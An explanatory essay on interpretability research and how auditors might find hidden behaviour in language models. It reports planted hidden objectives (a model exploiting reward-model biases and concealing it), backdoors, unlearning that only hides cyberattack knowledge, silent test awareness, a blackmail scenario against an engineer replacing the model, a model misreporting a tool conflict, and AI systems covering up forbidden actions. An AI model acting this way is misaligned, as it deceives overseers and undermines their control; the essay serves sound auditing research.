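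In a test on four-layer models, researchers changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote where a double one belonged. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results show that a sparse model can help find meaningful directions in a dense one, but not that the two have the same circuits. The researchers also suggest bridging the two models only for a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than covering everything a frontier model does.

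### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was less clear on one of three tasks. Drori then looked for signs that the search was producing circuits the original model doesn't use.

Drori searched a language model for a circuit that continues a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she", which needed about ten nodes. He then changed the task to an absurd one, in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on ordinary text would not learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model was already doing the task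 that way.

Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next pronoun matches the first person's gender. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The original model didn't do this, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But many of the circuits found in 77 successful searches from different random starting points were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences. These circuits were sufficient on the search examples but didn't describe the model's behavior on slightly different ones.

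Some of the problem comes from how Drori removed parts of the model. Drori set activations to zero, which gave smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' method of freezing them at their averages. Drori now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but says it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The model's normalisation steps also helped the search find unfaithful circuits, because they amplify whatever signal is left after most of the model is removed. Holding the normalisation fixed made the circuits much larger.

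As Drori says, these results cast more doubt on the search method than on sparse training. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is still credible because it predicted errors in the complete model. But circuits that have passed only the usual tests need more checking, and the comparison of circuit sizes may change with a stricter test. The same caution probably applies to other methods that remove most of a model at once, including the test that Arora and colleagues used for their neuron circuits.

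### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition builds the stricter test into the search. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach. It proposed writing a network's parameters as a sum of components, so that each input uses as few components as possible and those components are as simple as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this to all of a small language model except the embedding tables, which convert between tokens and activations. That model, the one with 67 million parameters mentioned earlier, appears to be the largest decomposed this fully with this approach as of late 2026.

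They write each weight matrix W as

W ≈ Σ u_c · v_cᵀ,

where each piece c reads along v_c and writes along u_c. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1. If a piece has an importance of 0, one should be able to run it at any strength from zero to full without changing the model's output. If its importance is 0.4, any strength from 0.4 up should be safe. Training tests this with random combinations of strengths, and also with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

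This deals with parts that cancel each other out, since a harmful combination will eventually switch off one and leave the other on. It also explains why the number of pieces stays steady when the researchers allow more of them. Suppose the method split one real mechanism into ten near-copies, each marked important on different text. On any one input, the other nine would be marked unimportant, so the tests would switch some of them on. The combined effect would be too strong and the output would be wrong.

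The finished decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 given earlier leaves out very rarely used pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues report how much of the original training it would take to reach the same loss, the measure Bushnaq called for in 2024.

| What is running | Loss | Share of original training needed |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
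| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row matters most for a short explanation. A model that uses only the roughly 205 pieces marked as important at each position performs about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. This compares well with the 10% from earlier work that replaced just one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder, although the models are very different in size. The reduced model still lacks much of what the original learned in the rest of its training.

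When the researchers search longer for the harmful combinations mentioned earlier, they find more damaging ones. The KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change, was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They argue that perfect robustness may not be desirable, and that a long search might break even a correct description by exploiting random noise. That seems reasonable, but nobody has established how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

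Unlike attribution graphs, the method covers attention. Many language models have an attention head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers have usually treated such a head as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of pieces produced this behaviour across several heads in one layer. Removing one piece of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. A list with one entry per head would have split this mechanism across several entries.

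### How the list grows with coverage

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a way to estimate how many circuits a complete list would need in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that everything a model learns consists of separate skills, or "quanta", such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. They write that if this is right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta".

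In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill, and having that skill lowers the loss on the prediction by a fixed amount. A model learns the most frequently used skills first. The k-th most common skill is relevant to a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant. After a model has learned n skills, the avoidable loss that remains comes from all the skills it hasn't learned:

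Σ over k > n of k^(−(α+1)) ≈ n^(−α)/α.

The remaining loss is therefore proportional to n^(−α), and halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills. If α is 0.1, that is 2^10 = 1,024 times as many. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the Pythia language models, which means about 4,200 times as many.

The same formula shows how much a list of the most common skills would cover. With α = 0.1, the figures are roughly:

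| Skills on the list | Predictions that need a skill not on the list |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 million | 24% |
| 1 billion | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 6% |

A real model has a finite number of skills, so its list would end. If a model had a billion skills, the million most common would account for about 87% of the predictions that its skills help with. A list of those million would summarise the model's ordinary behaviour very well but omit 99.9% of its skills. Gao and colleagues managed one circuit per day by hand. At that rate, even the shorter list would take about 4,000 working years, so AI systems would have to do most of the work.

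Some evidence supports the assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory predicts. But they built the task out of separate skills, so the result shows only that the mechanism is possible.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for skills in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 predictions according to which parameters each one would adjust in training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, whereas the measured scaling of the models implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but they give very different estimates of how long a list of skills would be. An exponent of −1.24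 means α = 0.24, so halving the remaining loss takes 18 times as many skills, whereas with −1.08 it takes thousands of times as many.

Other evidence counts against the theory. On most tokens, Pythia models improved gradually over several sizes, whereas a prediction that depended on one skill should improve suddenly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions may use many skills, but acknowledge that it could be simpler to assume that learning is smooth. If it is smooth, there would be no definite number of skills to list. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls during training. It proposes alternative models of learning, including one in which skills are learned one after another.

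*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds on the theory to describe what happens when developers run short of new text. Repeating text doesn't supply new rare skills, so the number of such skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of unique text. If this is right, two models of the same size trained on different amounts of unique text could need lists of very different lengths to describe their decision logic.

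Even if the count of skills is right, a list of parts could be much shorter, because many skills can share the same parts. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has about 10,000 pieces, and each prediction uses a combination of around 200 of them. It may be practical to list all the pieces but not all the combinations.

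## What a list would show an auditor looking for hidden behaviour

Suppose an auditor has a finished list of a language model's units, reads every label and finds nothing dangerous. The auditor would like to conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour, which is conduct that ordinary testing doesn't show. That follows only if four other things are true:

- The list accounts for what the model does on every input it could receive, including inputs nobody has tried.
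- The labels are right.
- Whatever the list leaves unexplained is harmless.
- No group of harmless units does something harmful together.

### Inputs nobody has tried

A list of interactions for an input that lacks the trigger can't reveal the hidden behaviour, however accurate the list is. Every masked version of that input also lacks the trigger, as in the bank example. Two models that differ only in how they respond to the trigger would therefore have the same AND interactions on that input, with zero error for both. A list for a prompt that contains the trigger might expose it, but an auditor who had that prompt could see the behaviour by running the model on it.

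A dictionary of features applies to any prompt, but an autoencoder learns its entries from a sample of text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden motivation, partly by training it on invented documents. AI agents could uncover the motivation with the help of an autoencoder whose training text included those documents, but failed when the documents were missing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that autoencoders may therefore work mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating data. Someone auditing a real model might not have its training data or know which part matters.

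A network's neurons are the same whatever text an analyst samples, but their labels can depend on the sample because they usually come from the texts that activated each neuron.

### Labels, leftovers and combinations

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. But the one for the "John" neuron doesn't mention John. Even if 99.9% of the labels on a list of 34 million were right, 34,000 would be wrong, and the auditor wouldn't know which.

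Even a safe model may have alarming labels in its list. The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online project from 2026, tested each of the 442,368 neurons in the open model Qwen3-8B by asking the model "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's output vector added to the residual stream and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, including one that read "I am a smallpox virus," the model said it was someone or something other than an AI.

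The strongest pushes were larger than the typical size of the whole residual stream at that layer, so they put the model in a state that ordinary text might never produce. The results are therefore not evidence of 34,220 hidden personas, but an auditor who treated every odd reply as a warning would have tens of thousands of cases to investigate in an ordinary model. To dismiss a case, the auditor would need to know when the neuron is active in normal use and what else is active with it.

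The unexplained part of a model can also be large. In 2024, Bushnaq estimated how much worse a model predicts text when the activations at one layer are replaced with the best autoencoder reconstructions then available. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The reconstructions therefore lacked much of what the model had gained from training, and an auditor would need some other way to show that the missing part was safe. A high R² wouldn't be enough, because a reconstruction can have one and still miss a rare rule completely.

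Even when the list is complete and every label is right, an auditor who reads it one unit at a time can miss behaviour that comes from a combination of units, as the earlier example of the neurons for a year and a company showed. So the auditor has to check at least pairs of units, and perhaps larger groups.

### How long an inspection would take

The table assumes that one person spends a minute on each item and never stops to sleep.

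| What the auditor checks | Number of items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary | 34 million | 65 years |
| Pairs of those features | 6 × 10^14 | 1.1 billion years |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 10 months |
| Pairs of those neurons | 1 × 10^11 | 200,000 years |

An auditor who spent one minute on each of the 34 million features, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 280 years. Skipping the features that never activated would cut this by almost two thirds, but the dictionary covers only one layer of the model.

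AI agents have already made it practical to check single units. For the Neuron Persona Library, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted 884,736 replies into categories and rated how strange and how coherent they were. A person spending a minute on each reply would need more than seven working years.

The results may be rougher than a person's. No human has checked the labels, and about a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer processed at the same time. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the project ran them in three different groupings. The project used a single prompt, and a neuron may behave differently on another.

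Checking every pair of neurons or features is still far from feasible. Pushing every pair of Qwen3-8B's neurons in all four combinations of up and down would take about 390 billion replies, 442,367 times as many as the project's single pushes. If 10,000 agents each checked one feature per minute, they would finish the 34 million features in less than three days, but checking every pair at the same rate would take them about 110,000 years.

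An auditor could save time by checking only pairs of features that are active together. Fewer than 300 features in that dictionary are active on a typical token, which makes at most about 45,000 pairs. Many of the same pairs would recur across a sample of ordinary text, so the total might be manageable. But two features that are active together only when a trigger is present would never appear together in the sample, and those are the pairs an auditor most needs to find. The shortcut is sensible for studying what a model usually does, but it brings back the problem of untried inputs.

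### An audit of a planted motivation

In practice, auditors investigate suspicions instead of reading everything. Researchers test auditing methods on models with planted behaviours, so they know what an audit should find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes one such model, which was trained on invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were silly, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, and some were harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. In the second, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases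 and to hide that it was doing so.

To succeed, an auditor has to establish that the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in strange places, serve to exploit what it has learned about flaws in reward models, not just notice the habits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether their new tool, the natural language autoencoder, would help. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

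1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in ordinary English.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and teaches the second to rebuild more accurately.

Both copies are first trained on text summaries, because without that step the first one produces nonsense. The trained tools explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, no more than many ordinary dictionaries do. Their advantage is that a description can express any idea that fits into a few hundred words, whereas a dictionary can only combine its existing entries. But the tools don't provide a list to go through, so an auditor can't use them to check everything in a model.

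The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about a dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the text, because nobody can look up the model's reasoning.

For the audit, the researchers used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the 2025 paper. The agent could chat with the model, and in some runs it could also search training data, read descriptions from the new tool or inspect the features of a sparse autoencoder. Neither the new tool nor the autoencoder had been trained on the Oxford documents.

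| Training data the agent could search | Adding natural language descriptions | Adding autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the motive | No reliable gain |
| First stage only | No gain; searching already worked well | No reliable gain |
| Both stages | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read the tool's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The chocolate feature's label was accurate but sounded harmless, and it gave the auditor no reason to suspect a motive shared with other behaviours.

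The middle row shows that an auditor can sometimes find the answer without access to the network's internals. With only the first-stage data, the agent often ran a text search for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with more data did worse, apparently because they expected the problem to come from the later stage of training and spent most of their time searching there.

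The tool's success comes with two caveats. First, the tool starts as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contain what the model learned from the Oxford documents. The researchers regard this as a way of drawing out the model's hidden knowledge, which is fair, and an auditor of a real model could do the same. Second, they changed an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from inside the model. They argue that the old rule undervalued such evidence, but the change favours tools like theirs.

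The descriptions also varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the motive behind them. An auditor who had read only the later layer could have seen no mention of reward models and concluded that there was nothing to find. The tool mainly helped agents connect odd habits they had already seen, and didn't significantly increase the number they discovered.

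### Behaviour that nobody planted

The same tool has helped with real problems whose answers nobody knew in advance. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. Descriptions of the activations referred to the language of the reply long before the model started writing in it, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found some. The result is convincing because the training data confirmed a guess based on the model's internals.

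In another case, the researchers rigged a tool for running code to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve the problem with the tool, the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result. Neither method required a full account of the model, and using one to check the other gave better evidence than either would have alone.

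The researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any of the tokens' descriptions referred to being tested. This flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything to suggest that it had recognised a test. For comparison, they flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

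The tool missed cases where the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and it made such remarks more often than the tool flagged them. This was partly because the tool sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Even its descriptions of the tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test. The tool is good for finding hidden awareness of tests, but a negative result isn't strong evidence that there is none.

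### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor can make the search much shorter by comparing a model with the version it came from. Developers often make a new model by finetuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If an auditor trusts the original, they can focus on what the extra training changed instead of examining everything the model does.

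Shone and Dunlap did this with neurons. They compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models with three kinds of planted behaviour:

- Backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present.
- Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general.
- Subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it.

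Researchers found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models, and developed ways to find such behaviours from the parameters. Finetuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so an auditor can carry over much of what is known about the original model's neurons instead of labelling them all again.

Suppose finetuning noticeably changes 500 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. At one minute each, a person could inspect those 500 in about eight hours, while inspecting every neuron would take ten months without a break. At the same speed, inspecting all 124,750 pairs of the changed neurons would take one person 87 days without a break, or 10,000 agents about 12 minutes. Deciding what counts as a noticeable change is the hard part, because tiny changes to many neurons could add up.

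Shone and Dunlap also studied a behaviour that developers hadn't intended to plant. Unlearning methods are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, through a mechanism resembling a backdoor. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test scores would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

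For detecting harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, they needed no training, so an auditor could use them without labelled examples of the behaviour in question.

An even simpler comparison needs no list of neurons. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* ran the original and finetuned models on the same unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. It averaged the difference at each of the first few tokens and used a tool to translate the result into words, which revealed what the finetuning had been about. Adding the difference back into a model's activations made the model write text that resembled the finetuning data in style and content. An AI agent with this information identified the purpose of the finetuning with high accuracy and did far better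 than agents that could only talk to the model.

Because the trace appears even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour, the auditor doesn't have to guess which input triggers it. But the researchers suspect that the traces are a kind of overfitting to a very narrow set of examples. They warn that models trained this way may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly, such as chat assistants. A method that does very well on planted behaviours could therefore do much worse on a commercial model.

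Comparison also depends on having a trustworthy earlier version. It can show what finetuning added, but it wouldn't reveal something dangerous that the original model had already learned from its main training data, because behaviour that both versions share cancels out in the subtraction.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

An auditor can measure how often a method works by testing it on planted behaviours. The more often it works, the more reassuring it is when the method finds nothing. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour, and that the method never raises a false alarm.

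| Share of such behaviours the method finds | Chance that one is present after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An incomplete method can therefore provide a lot of reassurance if it is good, but a weak one provides almost none, however thorough the auditor's report looks. The calculation assumes that the method finds real hidden behaviours as often as planted ones, which may not be true given the concern about overfitting. Running five searches wouldn't necessarily help, because all five might miss the same things.

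The chance also never reaches zero. That is acceptable for many decisions, such as whether to release a model with some monitoring, but not for proving that a model will never deceive its users. Even a complete account of the network may not be enough for that proof, because in theory there may be no efficient way to work out all its consequences.

### Whether completeness is worth pursuing

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing tasks that give clear feedback and where success would change researchers' minds about their progress. The team now thinks it would have learned faster about sparse autoencoders by testing whether they were useful than by measuring their reconstruction error.

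The team's leader, Neel Nanda, already doubted that guarantees were possible. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying, "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" to give the robust guarantees some people want. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarised the alternative as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, and relying on other techniques to fill the gaps. This would be valuable for monitoring. If the misses were random, repeated monitoring would probably detect a concept that the model kept using. But they might not be random. A tool that could never detect one particular concept might still meet the 90% target, and repeated monitoring wouldn't help with that concept.

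Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Its main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science.

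Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than any proof that the old goal is impossible. AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and developers need to find out why. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read activations could help even if they cover only part of the model.

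*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that this approach will gradually displace the search for understanding. Researchers who study a model's internals use extra resources, and then have to compete with less demanding methods that ignore the internals. Projects survive by winning these comparisons, whether or not they explain anything. The post argues that natural language autoencoders fail even as a way of understanding models, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented.

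The complaint about tracing is a good reason not to base a safety guarantee on these descriptions. But the Russian replies show that a description can be useful before anyone can trace it, as long as there is an independent way to check what it suggests. It is also reasonable to ask how an auditing tool compares with methods that take less work. If searching the training data finds the problem in a few minutes, an auditor should do that first.

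In the comments on DeepMind's announcement, one critic argued that researchers can rarely predict how a major scientific breakthrough will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. If so, a field that funds only work with a clear route to an application could miss the discoveries that would make complete understanding possible. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from partial improvements, and that some people believe such improvements can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

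Cammarata thinks complete understanding is closer than the two laboratories' decisions might suggest. Cammarata proposes studying a network's neurons and circuits directly, with large numbers of AI agents testing explanations of them, instead of first trying to extract a hypothetical list of features. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. That would be very useful for auditing particular behaviours, especially when an earlier version of the model is available for comparison. A guarantee that no behaviour is hidden would require understanding the remaining neurons too. If researchers couldn't explain 2% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden behaviour could depend on any of the roughly 9,000 left unexplained.
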